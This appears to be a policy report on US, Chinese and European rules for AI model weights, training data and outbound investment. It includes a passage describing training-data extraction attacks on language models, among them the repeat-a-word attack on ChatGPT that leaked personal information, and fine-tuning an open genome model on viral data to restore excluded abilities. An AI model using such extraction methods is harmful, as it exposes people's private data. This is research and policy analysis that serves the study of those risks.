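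The department does not treat a model as a copy of its training data, but a model can violate the rule if it works like one. This seems a sensible test, but the department didn't explain how developers should apply it. One commenter pointed out that preventing models from reproducing sensitive data is still an area of research, and asked that developers be liable only for what they actually knew. Another objected that the chatbot example could turn any technology that is vulnerable to attack into a covered transaction. The department found both comments not specific enough to act on and kept the "should have known" standard.

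### How much a model remembers

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and training raises the probability of the token that actually came next. A model can do this by learning general patterns, such as grammar or the usual treatment for an infection, or by storing a particular passage. Researchers call this storage "memorization" and usually test for it by giving the model the start of a passage and checking whether it continues word for word.

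For a continuation of 50 tokens, the chance of an exact match is the product of the 50 separate probabilities:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀.

For P to reach one half, the model must give the right token an average probability of about 98.6 percent at each step. No one could guess ordinary prose that well, so a high P is strong evidence that the model has stored the passage.

Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, applied this calculation to whole books. They split each book into overlapping passages, used the first half of each passage as a prompt and computed the probability that the model would produce the exact second half. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce passages covering about 42 percent of the first Harry Potter novel, each with more than a 50 percent chance. The share was tiny for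 most books. They concluded that the largest models do not memorize most books, although this model had memorized a few almost entirely.

People can also extract training data without having the weights. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. The model eventually stopped and sometimes printed text from its training data. The team counted only long exact matches with a large collection of web text, and recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages with $200 worth of queries. About 17 percent of the outputs they examined contained memorized personal information, such as email addresses and phone numbers. The attack made the model emit training data about 150 times as often as in normal use, so a developer who tested only ordinary prompts would have badly underestimated the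 leak.

Most of what these teams recovered was public text, some of which had probably appeared many times in the training data. Researchers recovered much less in an early study of medical records. For *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?* (2021), Lehman, Jain and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model by today's standards, on hospital notes into which they had inserted invented patient names, then tried to get the model to connect the names with the patients' illnesses. Simple methods mostly failed, though the team warned that better attacks might work. Modern models are thousands of times larger, and larger models memorize more.

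Fine-tuning could make matters worse, because the data set is small and developers often run through it several times. Developers can reduce the risk by removing duplicates and stopping training early. The only method with a mathematical guarantee is differential privacy, in which the developer limits how far any one record can move the weights and adds random noise. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one person's records, and any set S of possible resulting models,

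Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, including a particular patient makes any given outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely as it would be without that patient. This severely limits what anyone can learn about the patient from the model. But the noise makes the model less accurate, often noticeably when the data set is small.

A model can hold an exact copy of one document and almost nothing of the next, so this evidence doesn't support treating all weights as copies of their training data or as free of it. The developer can only find out what a model holds by testing it. Someone with the weights can test far more thoroughly than an API customer, because they can compute the probabilities directly, remove any output filter and try as often as they like. A developer might therefore reasonably sell API access to a model trained on sensitive records but refuse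 to hand over its weights.

### The European and NIH tests

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, answered a similar question in *Opinion 28/2024* (2024). EU data protection law does not apply to anonymous information, and the Irish regulator had asked when a model trained on personal data is anonymous. The board said regulators must decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood is insignificant both that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model and that a user could obtain such data through queries, on purpose or by accident. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

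The Board expects developers to document how they chose and cleaned the data, what privacy methods they used in training and how the model withstood known attacks. A developer without these records will have trouble claiming that its model is anonymous. A few months earlier, however, Hamburg's data protection authority had argued in a discussion paper that large language models store no personal data, since they hold only fragments of words and statistical relationships between them. The extraction results are hard to reconcile with that view, because a person can read a phone number that a model reproduces, regardless of how the number was represented in the weights.

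The European test is stricter than the American one in two respects. It has no minimum volume, so a model that reveals one patient's diagnosis may contain personal data. The developer must also show that leakage is unlikely, whereas the Justice Department would have to show that an American company knew or should have known that it was giving access to bulk data. The consequences also differ, since a European developer whose model contains personal data needs a legal basis for using it, which it may well have, while an American company is banned from licensing such a model to a covered person.

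The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) takes a simpler approach to its controlled-access human genomic data. Researchers must apply to use the data and promise not to pass it on. *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) bars them from sharing generative models trained on the data, or the models' parameters, with people who lack approval, and from keeping them once the project ends. The restriction applies whether or not a model leaks its training data, so researchers do not have to run extraction tests.

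The NIH rule is easy to follow and hard to evade, but it also restricts models that reveal nothing about their training data and wastes the work that went into them. That may be justified for genomes, which identify people for life and reveal information about their relatives. It would be harder to justify for a general model trained on a few thousand genomes among trillions of words.

The Justice Department's rule exempts transactions conducted under a federal grant, so a federally funded hospital could share genomic data with a Chinese laboratory if its grant covered the sharing. The department notes that the hospital must still follow the funder's conditions.

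### A hospital licenses a model

Suppose a US hospital group removes the names from 12,000 patients' records and fine-tunes an open-weight model on them to draft discharge letters. It then licenses the model to a company in Singapore that is 60 percent owned by a firm in Beijing.

The hospital could not sell the records to the company because they are bulk data and the company's Beijing owner makes it a covered person. Whether the hospital may license the model to the company depends on how many patients' records the company could extract from the model.

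The rule covers access to bulk data, which suggests that the threshold should count only people whose records can be recovered. In that case, if a model can be made to reproduce 200 patients' notes, that would be a serious breach of privacy but would not violate the rule, since the company would have access to data on only 200 people. The company would have to recover records on more than 83 percent of the patients to cross the 10,000-person threshold. No extraction study described here comes close to that for medical notes. The Justice Department might instead count everyone in the training set once the model can reveal any of their records. Its chatbot example doesn't settle the question, because the model in it can disclose the bulk data as such.

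If some of the records include genetic tests, the threshold falls to 100 people, and a model that revealed records on 101 of the 12,000 patients, less than 1 percent, would exceed it. That level of leakage is much more plausible. The hospital could avoid the problem by removing genetic results before training, though this might make the model worse at drafting letters for cancer patients.

| Variation | Result under the Data Security Program |
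|---|---|
| The hospital sells the records | Prohibited |
| Careful testing recovers no records from the model | Probably allowed |
| Testing recovers 200 patients' records, with no genetic results in the data | Probably allowed, though the department could disagree |
| Testing recovers 200 patients' records, some with genetic results | Probably prohibited |
| The hospital advertises a model trained on soldiers' records, and it reveals some of them | Probably prohibited at any volume |
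| A Beijing firm does the fine-tuning for the hospital | Restricted; prohibited if the records include bulk genomic data |
| The licensee is a French company with no Chinese owner, and the model reveals bulk data | Allowed if the contract bars resale to covered persons |

The hospital should test the model before licensing it and keep the results. If it did no tests and the model leaked training data, the hospital would struggle to argue that it could not reasonably have known, given how much researchers have published about memorization. Tests that found no leaks would be a good but not certain defense, since the department has declined to create a safe harbor for companies that do due diligence. The hospital could also ask the department for an advisory opinion or apply for a license. The department aims to decide license applications within 45 days.

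In the French case, the hospital would also have to report any known or suspected breach of the resale clause within 14 days.

The Data Security Program covers commercial deals, so it appears not to reach a free public release of the model. If the hospital posted the weights online for free, it would not be selling or licensing them to a covered person for payment, even though the Beijing firm could download the same file. US medical privacy law might still forbid the release, and the hospital should not release the model anyway if it leaks patient data.

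### What the rule leaves out

The bulk-data rule does not cover most of the data that developers use to train language models. Its definition of sensitive personal data excludes data that does not relate to an individual and data that is lawfully available in widely distributed media. These exclusions apply to most web text, whether or not it mentions people.

The rule doesn't cover computer code either, for the same reason. A company's private code base may be a valuable trade secret, but the rule expressly excludes trade secrets. Export controls can apply to the code, but it will normally be classified as EAR99 unless it has a listed use.

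Synthetic data is a harder case. If a model generates records for 50,000 fictional patients, those records are not about any American and so probably fall outside the rule. But a model that has memorized real records may reproduce some of them in its output. The department did not address this, though its chatbot example suggests that copied records would count. A developer that sells synthetic medical data to a covered person would therefore need to compare it with the original records to find any copies.

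Expert-written reasoning examples may be the most valuable training data the rule doesn't cover. Developers pay mathematicians, programmers and scientists to write difficult problems with worked solutions, then train models on them. If 10,000 problems take an expert three hours each at $100 an hour, the set costs $3 million. As long as the file doesn't include personal data about the experts, such as their bank details, a US company could sell it to a company in Shanghai without violating the Data Security Program.

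In most cases, the export rules would not stop the sale either. ECCN 4E091 never covered training data, and a general set of mathematics problems would be EAR99 at most. The company would need a license if the buyer was on the Entity List or the solutions contained listed technology. Fine-tuning data is therefore not a separate legal category. Its treatment depends on whether it describes Americans or contains controlled know-how, regardless of how much it would improve a model.

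This is defensible given the Data Security Program's purpose. The Department of Justice distinguishes the program from export controls, which it says do not address the flow of sensitive personal data. But the program in turn does not address model abilities, and no US rule restricts a data set because it would give a rival's model a dangerous ability.

The Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act of 2024 fills only part of the gap left by the Justice Department's rule. It covers private communications, photos and information about minors, which resemble chatbot training data much more than the rule's six categories do. But the Act applies only to data brokers that trade in data they did not collect themselves, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces it case by case. It would not cover a social media company that sold its own users' messages. The Justice Department's rule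 would cover that sale only if the messages contained enough of its six kinds of data and did not qualify as exempt personal communications.

### Grading biological data by hazard

The clearest gap is data about dangerous pathogens. The Department of Justice excluded pathogen-specific data from its definition of human 'omic data after a commenter stressed that such data is important for public health. The rule also does not cover measurements showing which mutations help a virus escape human antibodies, because they do not identify anyone. Biologists publish most such findings, and the published ones fall outside the export rules too.

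*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues, Science, 2026) proposes sorting biological data into five "Biosecurity Data Levels", numbered 0 to 4, by how much the data could help a model do harm. The scheme follows the model of the biosafety levels that laboratories use for handling dangerous organisms. Almost all biological data would stay open at the lowest level. Access would be stricter for data that connects a virus's genetic sequence to traits such as how easily it spreads, how severe a disease it causes or how well it evades immunity, and strictest for data on making human viruses more dangerous.

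The argument for this is that biological models learn such connections from a fairly small set of expensive laboratory measurements. Unlike web text, this data comes from a limited number of institutions, and their funders can set conditions on sharing it. The proposal could therefore work through grant terms and data repositories, much like the NIH policy on genomes, without a new export control or a dispute over whether data is speech.

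Some developers already leave out hazardous data voluntarily. The Arc Institute, a research organization in California, excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the training data of Evo 2, its open-weight model of DNA sequences. Black, Pannu and colleagues (2025) tested this safeguard in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* by fine-tuning Evo 2 on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect humans. The model became better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen. It could also pick out mutations that help the Covid virus escape immunity, although the fine-tuning set contained no Covid sequences. Its score on that task was only 0.6, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

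The experiment shows why access to data matters once weights are public. Anyone who can get the data that Evo 2's developers left out can download the model and fine-tune it on that data. The viral genomes that Black and colleagues used were easy to get, but detailed measurements of what individual mutations do are scarcer, and adding those might restore much more of the missing ability.

The proposal has drawbacks. Vaccine developers and public health agencies need the same measurements, often quickly and across borders, and a scientist in a poorer country may find it hard to get approval. Someone also has to assign the levels, sometimes before anyone knows what a data set will show. The scheme could do little about data that is already public, because thousands of people have copies, so it would be most useful for experiments that nobody has done yet.

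## Outbound investment rules and AI developers

Export controls and the Data Security Program restrict the information that Americans send abroad. Treasury's outbound investment rule restricts their foreign investments and the help that investors tend to give companies they partly own. Whether Americans may invest in a company depends on the size and purpose of its AI models, but the rule does not stop anyone from sending that company weights or data.

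### What the 2023 order was for

President Biden signed Executive Order 14105 on August 9, 2023. He used the emergency-powers statute to declare that certain countries were exploiting US investment to develop technology for their armed forces and intelligence services, and told Treasury to write rules on investment in semiconductors, quantum technology and AI. The order covered only China, including Hong Kong and Macau. The resulting regulation, 31 CFR Part 850, took effect on January 2, 2025.

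China has plenty of its own capital, so the rule needs a justification other than a shortage of money there. U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), the October proposal to replace Part 850, cites the order's concern with "certain intangible benefits that often accompany U.S. investments". The order's examples were prestige, help with management, contacts with investors and skilled staff, access to markets and easier fundraising later.

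### Deals and companies the rule covers

Part 850, which the AGORA archive reproduces as U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule* (2024), applies when a US person knowingly does one of the following:

- buys shares in a covered company, or an instrument that can turn into shares;
- converts such an instrument into shares, if the investor acquired it after the rule took effect;
- lends to a covered company on terms that resemble ownership, such as a share of profits or the right to appoint directors;
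- buys, leases or builds operations in China that will create a covered company or bring a Chinese company into covered work;
- enters a joint venture with a Chinese party, anywhere in the world, that will do covered work;
- takes a limited partner's stake in a foreign fund that will probably invest in Chinese companies in the three fields, if the fund then makes a covered investment.

US persons include American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, American companies, and anyone physically in the United States. They must also take all reasonable steps to stop foreign companies they control from making investments the rule bans. An American executive at a foreign company may not approve such an investment on its behalf, but can comply by taking no part in the decision.

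A covered company is a Chinese company that does covered work, or a parent company if such companies account for more than half of its revenue, profit or spending. A company is Chinese if it has its headquarters, main place of business or registration in China, or if Chinese persons own at least half of it. Nationality matters more here than in the Data Security Program. Chinese citizens who live in Paris count as Chinese persons unless they are also US citizens or permanent residents. If two of them own half of a French AI start-up, it is potentially covered.

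### The tests for AI

Treasury sorts AI developers by what their systems are for and by how much compute went into training them.

| The company develops an AI system that | Result for an American investor |
|---|---|
| is designed only for military, government-intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or that the company intends for such use | Prohibited |
| took more than 10²⁵ operations to train | Prohibited |
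| took more than 10²⁴ operations to train, mainly on biological sequence data | Prohibited |
| is designed for military, government-intelligence or mass-surveillance use, among others | Notice to Treasury |
| the company intends for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or the control of robots | Notice to Treasury |
| took more than 10²³ operations to train | Notice to Treasury |
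| meets none of these tests | No duty |

A deal that would otherwise need only a notice becomes prohibited if the company is on the Entity List or one of several other US blacklists.

The notice threshold of 10²³ operations is low. At the 40 percent efficiency assumed earlier for the November chip rule, 758 H100s would pass it in about four days. The ban threshold, 10²⁵, is a tenth of the threshold in ECCN 4E091. Treasury's lower figure is reasonable, since BIS wanted to catch the few models whose weights were dangerous to export, while Treasury wants to catch companies on their way to building such models.

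As a measure of how good a company is, the 10²⁵ line has not done well. DeepSeek, the Chinese laboratory, reported training its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, with about 37 billion weights working on each token. Using the same 6ND formula as before,

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴,

which is a third of the amount that triggers a ban. V3 was the base for the model that alarmed American investors in January 2025. On compute alone, an American fund could have bought into DeepSeek that month and told Treasury afterwards.

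Unlike the export rules, these tests apply whether or not a developer has published its model. American investors cannot invest in a Chinese laboratory that trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, even if the laboratory publishes every model it makes. The ban covers the whole company, so it also applies to a stake in a food-delivery group that trains one such model.

Companies that build on other people's models are harder to classify. The definition of an AI system includes any software that runs partly on a model, but a company "develops" such a system only if it does something like designing or substantively modifying the underlying model. A shop that connects its website to someone else's chatbot has therefore not developed an AI system. Fine-tuning a third party's model purely for internal, non-commercial use does not count as development either, except for uses such as surveillance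 and penetration testing.

### What an investor has to find out

The rule depends on what the investor knows, and Treasury treats investors as knowing whatever a "reasonable and diligent inquiry" would have revealed. In judging an inquiry, Treasury considers what investors asked the company, which contractual assurances they sought, whether they checked public and commercial databases, and how they reacted to warning signs such as evasive answers.

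Usually only the developer knows how many operations a training run took. If it has published the size of the model and the number of training tokens, an investor can estimate the figure with the arithmetic above. Otherwise the investor has to ask the developer and get the answer written into the contract. An investor who asked properly and received a convincing lie is probably protected, but one who received no answer and invested anyway is not. An investor who learns after closing that the rule covered a deal has 30 days to tell Treasury, even if the rule bans that deal.

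Ordinary notices are due within 30 days after the deal closes. They describe the price, the commercial reasons for the deal, and the company's ownership and covered work. The investor is not asking for approval and may receive only an automatic acknowledgment.

The main exceptions are for investments that bring little influence. Americans may buy publicly traded securities, index funds and mutual funds. They may put up to $2 million into a private fund as a limited partner, or more if the fund promises in a binding contract not to use their money for covered deals. These exceptions do not apply if the investor gets rights beyond the usual protections for minority shareholders, such as a board seat. Americans may also buy out all of a company's Chinese owners if the company is no longer covered afterwards. Treasury can also exempt a deal in the national interest.

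The penalties match those for the bulk-data rule because both come from the same emergency-powers statute. Treasury can also force an investor to sell its stake, but no equivalent remedy exists for model weights.

### Four deals

An American venture fund wants to buy 8 percent of a start-up in Hangzhou. The start-up took an open model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and fine-tuned it on customer-service conversations, using negligible further compute. It has substantively modified the model, and the internal-use exception does not apply because it sells the result. The remaining question is whether the original developer's training counts toward the ban's compute threshold. The ban covers a company that develops a system "that is trained using" more than 10²⁵ operations, and Part 850 has no separate limit for additional training like the 25 percent test in 4E091.

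Read literally, those words cover the start-up. The exception for internal fine-tuning supports that reading, since it would be largely unnecessary if the original training never counted. A lawyer could answer that the rule was meant to identify companies able to train large models, and that this start-up has not shown that it can. A cautious fund would treat the stake as prohibited. If training the open model had taken 5 × 10²⁴ operations, the fund could invest and file a notice.

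In the second deal, an American developer and a Shenzhen company set up a joint venture in Singapore. The American developer contributes the weights of a closed model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and receives 40 percent of the shares, while the Shenzhen company contributes cash. If the venture will fine-tune the model for Asian customers, it will develop a system above the threshold, and the rule prohibits the American developer from joining. If the venture will only resell access to the unmodified model, it probably develops nothing, so the rule would not apply even though the venture receives the weights.

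The developer could instead sell the Shenzhen company a copy of the weights for a fee, which would give the company more control over the model than the banned venture would have. The sale is not an investment, and now that 4E091 is gone, it generally needs no export license either.

Part 850 exempts anything the emergency-powers exemptions protect, including the export of informational materials. The developer might argue that its contribution to the venture is such an export. This argument looks weak because the rule prohibits joining the venture and does not regulate the file.

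In the third deal, an American cloud company offers a Beijing start-up $5 million in computing credits for 6 percent of its shares. The rule covers acquiring equity whatever the investor gives for it, including credits. At $2.50 per hour for an H100, the credits would buy two million chip-hours, enough for roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so a model trained with them would be notifiable.

If the start-up has trained only small models, it is less clear that it was a covered company when the deal closed. But "develop" includes design work, and a start-up planning a large training run has arguably begun that work, so the cloud company would be wise to notify Treasury. Spread over a year, the credits would cover the use of about 230 chips, far below the level at which BIS requires a license for remote access. Treasury would learn of this computing only because the deal involves shares, and if the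 start-up paid cash for the same chips, neither Treasury nor BIS would learn of it.

If an American pension fund holds ordinary listed shares in a large Chinese technology company that trains models using well over 10²⁵ operations, the holding is exempt at any size as long as it carries no special rights. This exception fits the rule's purpose fairly well, because someone who buys listed shares from another shareholder gives the company no new money and usually no advice.

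| Deal | Part 850, in force now | Treasury's October 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 8 percent of a start-up that sells a fine-tuned open model | Probably prohibited | Prohibited |
| Joint venture that will fine-tune contributed weights | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Cloud credits for 6 percent of a start-up | Probably notifiable | Prohibited |
| Listed shares with no special rights | Exempt | Exempt |

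### Know-how that export controls miss

Suppose the partner who leads the venture fund's deal used to run training at an American laboratory. After investing, the partner would join the start-up's board, recommend engineers to hire, warn against approaches that failed elsewhere and explain which published methods work at scale. Most of this advice would be public knowledge or fall under EAR99, so the export rules would generally permit it. BIS could not easily write an entry to cover it, because nobody could describe the advice in advance. Treasury does not have to describe the advice or separate safety research from capabilities research, because its rule stops the partner from getting the shares and board seat that would give both sides a reason to talk.

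The rule on setting up operations works similarly. If an American developer opened a research office in Shanghai to train large models, engineers there would learn the company's methods on the job and could later take that knowledge to a competitor. Under export controls, an official would have to ask which technology the company had released to which employees. Under Part 850, opening the office to train the models is itself a prohibited transaction if training them will take more than 10²⁵ operations.

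However, the rule covers know-how only when it comes with an investment. The former head of training could advise the same start-up for a cash fee, and Part 850 would not apply. The partner could also take a job there and accept stock options, because the rule exempts shares individuals receive as pay. This may be the largest gap for AI, where a few experienced people can be worth more to a laboratory than a funding round. The BIS limits on helping foreign weapons programs do not cover work for an ordinary commercial laboratory.

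### What the COINS Act changes

The COINS Act, passed as part of the annual defense law, moves the program from emergency powers to the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute on industry and national security. Cleary Gottlieb, a law firm, points out that ending the program would now effectively require Congress to act. However, the provisions last seven years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China*.

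The act gave Treasury 450 days, until March 13, 2027, to write new regulations. Treasury published its proposal on October 22, 2026, as a new Part 851, and is taking comments until December 7. The proposal is not retroactive, according to a client alert from the law firm Wiley, *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026).

The act adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela to the countries of concern, but Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025) explains that Venezuela counts only while the Maduro regime governs it. Treasury left Venezuela out of the proposal, presumably because the regime no longer governs the country. The additions matter little for AI, since sanctions already prevent most American investment in the other four countries, and none of them has an AI industry comparable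 to China's.

Congress added supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the original three fields and let Treasury add more. Treasury proposes to add biotechnology. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) gives a very broad list of prohibited work, including the use of biological systems to make pharmaceutical compounds. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) adds DNA sequencing and bioinformatics tools. A Chinese company that trains models on protein or DNA sequences could therefore be off limits to US investors under both the AI and biotechnology categories.

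The change that matters most to AI developers is in Treasury's proposal, which drops the compute thresholds and the tests of purpose and bans investment in any covered company that develops a "super intelligence system", meaning an AI system. Rhodium Group attributes this to Treasury's recognition that the technology moves too fast for one benchmark to identify the advanced models. It reads the definition as including anything that runs on a model, such as agent software, industrial robots, self-driving cars and drones, which might make a stake in a company that makes robot vacuum cleaners illegal.

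The types of deal covered barely change. Covington (2025) found the act's definition of a covered transaction "essentially identical" to the existing one. But Treasury proposes to cover more companies, including any that a Chinese person can direct by contract or otherwise, and any with their main business activities in China, wherever their managers are based. Rhodium Group thinks this is a response to Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that had moved to Singapore, which made it hard for Treasury to justify reviewing an American venture firm's investment in it. American executives at foreign companies would also have to notify Treasury themselves of any notifiable deal they direct, whereas at present they only have to stay out of prohibited ones.

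Wiseman and Tang (2026) report in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* that the proposed rule would apply only above $50,000 and would still exclude many financial investments, including stock purchases.

The act also lets investors ask Treasury for confidential feedback on a proposed deal, a process similar to an advisory opinion, according to Latham & Watkins' *Congress Enacts Changes to Outbound Investment Security Program* (2025). This would help the fund considering the Hangzhou start-up, because the fund now has to rely on a lawyer's guess about whose training operations count. If Treasury adopts the flat ban, investors will have fewer such questions. They would mostly want to know whether a company develops AI at all and whether enough of the company is Chinese.

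### Is the money replaceable?

Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Wiseman and Tang that capital can speed up military-relevant capabilities "just as surely as technology transfer can". That is most plausible for young companies, because a well-known American backer helps them recruit engineers and convince later investors when they have little else to show.

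The rule also has a practical justification, which seems stronger. An investment leaves a record in contracts, bank transfers and shareholder lists, at least one party is subject to American courts, and Treasury can undo the deal years later. Officials trying to control exports of weights have none of these advantages. The government also learns something from notices about which Chinese companies Americans are funding, although the roughly 100 that Treasury received in the first 21 months are a small sample.

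The usual objection to outbound investment rules is that a good Chinese laboratory can raise money elsewhere. Suppose a laboratory wants to raise $200 million. If American investors would value it at $2 billion, it would sell them 10 percent of its shares. If the best offer without them values it at $1.7 billion, it sells about 12 percent. The founders are slightly poorer, but the training budget is the same. The rule reduces the budget only if other investors offer less money in total, and the Chinese state and large technology companies have strong reasons to fund the laboratories that most worry the US government. American chip controls probably constrain these laboratories more than a shortage of money does.

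The objection is weaker against the parts of the rule aimed at know-how, because a state fund in Hefei can replace an American partner's money much more easily than the partner's experience of training large models. But the rule is strictest about money and lenient about people, so the laboratory can still hire someone with that experience, as the exemption for stock options shows.

This weakens the case for the flat ban on AI more than the case for the current rule. The ban would be easier to apply, since an investor can readily see whether a company builds AI but can seldom verify how many operations it used to train a model. But it would also cover thousands of companies whose products have no military value, and for those companies the main effect would be to shift the returns to investors from other countries. Rhodium Group expects this to lead Washington to press its trading partners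 to adopt similar rules. Part 850 already gives them an incentive, because Treasury may exempt certain deals involving persons from a country that it judges to be addressing the same risks.

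## How China and Europe control the same assets

In October 2026, China proposed adding model weights to its export control list, with the same threshold as the United States, 10²⁶ training operations. The United States removed its only list entry for model weights the next month. The European Union and the United Kingdom have no such entry, but they can block individual exports or deals. They also restrict transfers of personal data to protect privacy.

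### China's technology catalogue

China's Commerce Ministry and Ministry of Science and Technology keep a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a license. The grounds for listing a technology include national security, public morality and human health, according to *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), an English translation by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. The catalogue prohibits the export of encryption technology for satellite links and of techniques for making Xuan paper, which is used for calligraphy. It covers know-how, and China has separate lists for dual-use items.

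On August 28, 2020, the ministries added 23 restricted categories. According to the law firm Steptoe, five of the added technologies concerned AI, including speech synthesis, voice recognition and the automated marking of exams. The addition that drew attention was "Personalized recommendation technology based on data analysis", in CSET's translation. Two weeks earlier, President Trump had ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the US business of TikTok, whose main asset is the algorithm that picks each user's next video. According to the law firm White & Case, the Commerce Ministry gave general reasons for the revision, such as regulating exports and protecting economic security. Whatever the motive, the revision meant that a buyer now needed Beijing's consent to get the algorithm.

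### What changed hands in the TikTok sale

Congress passed a law in 2024 that required ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business or lose access to the American market. A deal closed on January 22, 2026. Oracle, Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX each took 15 percent of a new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, according to Caixin Global (2026), and ByteDance kept 19.9 percent.

The new company received a license to use the algorithm, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank (FDD, 2026). ByteDance presumably still owns the algorithm, although the announcement did not make this fully clear (Trivium China, *TikTok announces deal to keep its US operation*, 2026). TikTok's existing US entities, which are outside the new company, kept advertising, marketing and online shopping. The new company stores American users' data on Oracle's servers, reviews the app's code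 and retrains the algorithm on American data, according to Fortune (2026).

TikTok's buyers got the use of the code and the right to train new weights on data that stays in the United States. Retraining replaces what the system has learned about viewers, but it does not by itself change the goal the system trains toward, such as keeping people watching, because engineers write that goal into the code. FDD adds that TikTok had already retrained the software on American data before the sale, so this part of the deal was a smaller change than it sounds.

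Both governments approved the deal, according to *TikTok launches joint venture to maintain US operations* (So, 2026). China treats licensing a technology for use abroad as an export, just as it does a sale, but a license leaves the Chinese owner with the technology and some say over its use. The 2020 entry probably did more to determine the form of the sale than to stop it.

### The Manus case

Manus is an AI agent that browses the web, writes reports and carries out other tasks for a user. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. After a $75 million funding round led by the American venture firm Benchmark in 2025, the company closed those offices, laid off staff and reincorporated in Singapore. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) describes this as a way around US limits on investment in Chinese AI. Meta bought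 the company in late December 2025 for more than $2 billion.

Chinese ministries opened an investigation within two weeks. In April 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) office that reviews foreign investments for security risks prohibited the purchase and told the parties to cancel it (Rong 2026, *跑不了了,中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, in the magazine South Reviews). Under China's rules on these reviews, the office can block an investment that threatens national security and, if the deal has already closed, order the parties to restore the situation that existed before it.

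The office thus used a power over foreign investment in China against an American company's purchase of a Singaporean one. The order makes sense only if the technology's origin matters more than the company's registered address. Rong reports that a research institute at Fudan University called what Manus did "bathing-style" expansion abroad, meaning that a company washes off its Chinese identity before a sale.

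Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus by June 12, according to *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order* (Lee, 2026). On August 11, Manus told users that it would delete some of the data generated since the acquisition and gave those affected until August 23 to back it up (*Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal*, 2026). The founders were back in control by September, but *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (China Money Network, 2026) describes the ownership as unresolved and mentions talk of Tencent becoming the largest shareholder.

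Meta can return shares and server access to their former owners more easily than it can return knowledge. Its engineers could have studied how the agent worked for more than five months between the purchase and the reported break.

Rhodium Group attributed part of the US Treasury's October proposal on outbound investment to the Manus case, and Rong considers the case an important cause of China's new export controls. A Chinese regulation on outbound investment also took effect on July 1, 2026. Rong says it governs where AI companies move their people and shares.

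Beijing may go further and control foreign investment directly. In 2026 the aggregator daily.dev summarized a report that China planned to require its leading AI start-ups to get government approval before accepting American investment. The report is weaker evidence than the Manus order because it describes only a plan. If China adopted the plan, an American fund investing in one of these start-ups would have to satisfy both governments.

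### The October 2026 draft

On October 16, 2026, the two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI. China's Commerce Ministry (2026), in its Announcement No. 48, took comments until November 15. The draft puts a large model's core technology on the restricted list if the model meets any one of three tests, according to Rong:

- training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
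- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its abilities rank among the top ten in the world.

The ranking test covers capable models that developers trained efficiently, which the abandoned American entry, ECCN 4E091, missed. A Chinese laboratory that reached the top ten with 10²⁵ operations would still need a license. A model leaves the list once ten better ones exist, unless it meets another test. But different benchmarks give different rankings, and a model could become restricted, or stop being restricted, while a company was negotiating its sale. The number of parameters is a cruder measure of ability, but an official can verify it from the model file alone, which is impossible for training compute.

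Rong applies the draft to several models. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 has more than 2 trillion parameters and is closed, so its weights would need a license. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max also have more than 2 trillion parameters, but their open versions are already public and would not need one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and is in the top ten, but it would not need one either because DeepSeek has published the weights.

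The draft also covers agents. For example, a planning system would qualify if it could break a task into 20 or more steps with sufficient accuracy and a success rate of at least 90 percent per step. The prohibited list would include agents that exceed a certain performance level and are built mainly for defense, core government work or critical infrastructure. It would also include AI techniques for generating malicious code. AI-assisted searching for software flaws would be restricted, but it is unclear whether that entry would cover a general-purpose model that happens to be good at finding them.

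#### Access, deployment and open release

In *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), an interview published by CCTV News, the Commerce Ministry's spokesperson explained what counts as an export. The main test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside, so foreigners may use a restricted model through an API, an app or a website without a license. Installing the model on servers abroad is an export because the weights leave China, but a company that uses its own overseas cloud can get an automatic license.

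This is close to the traditional American view of access, and the treatment of a company's own cloud resembles the exception BIS once made for American companies' data centers. China also exempts lightweight versions that run on a user's device, but the American entry did not.

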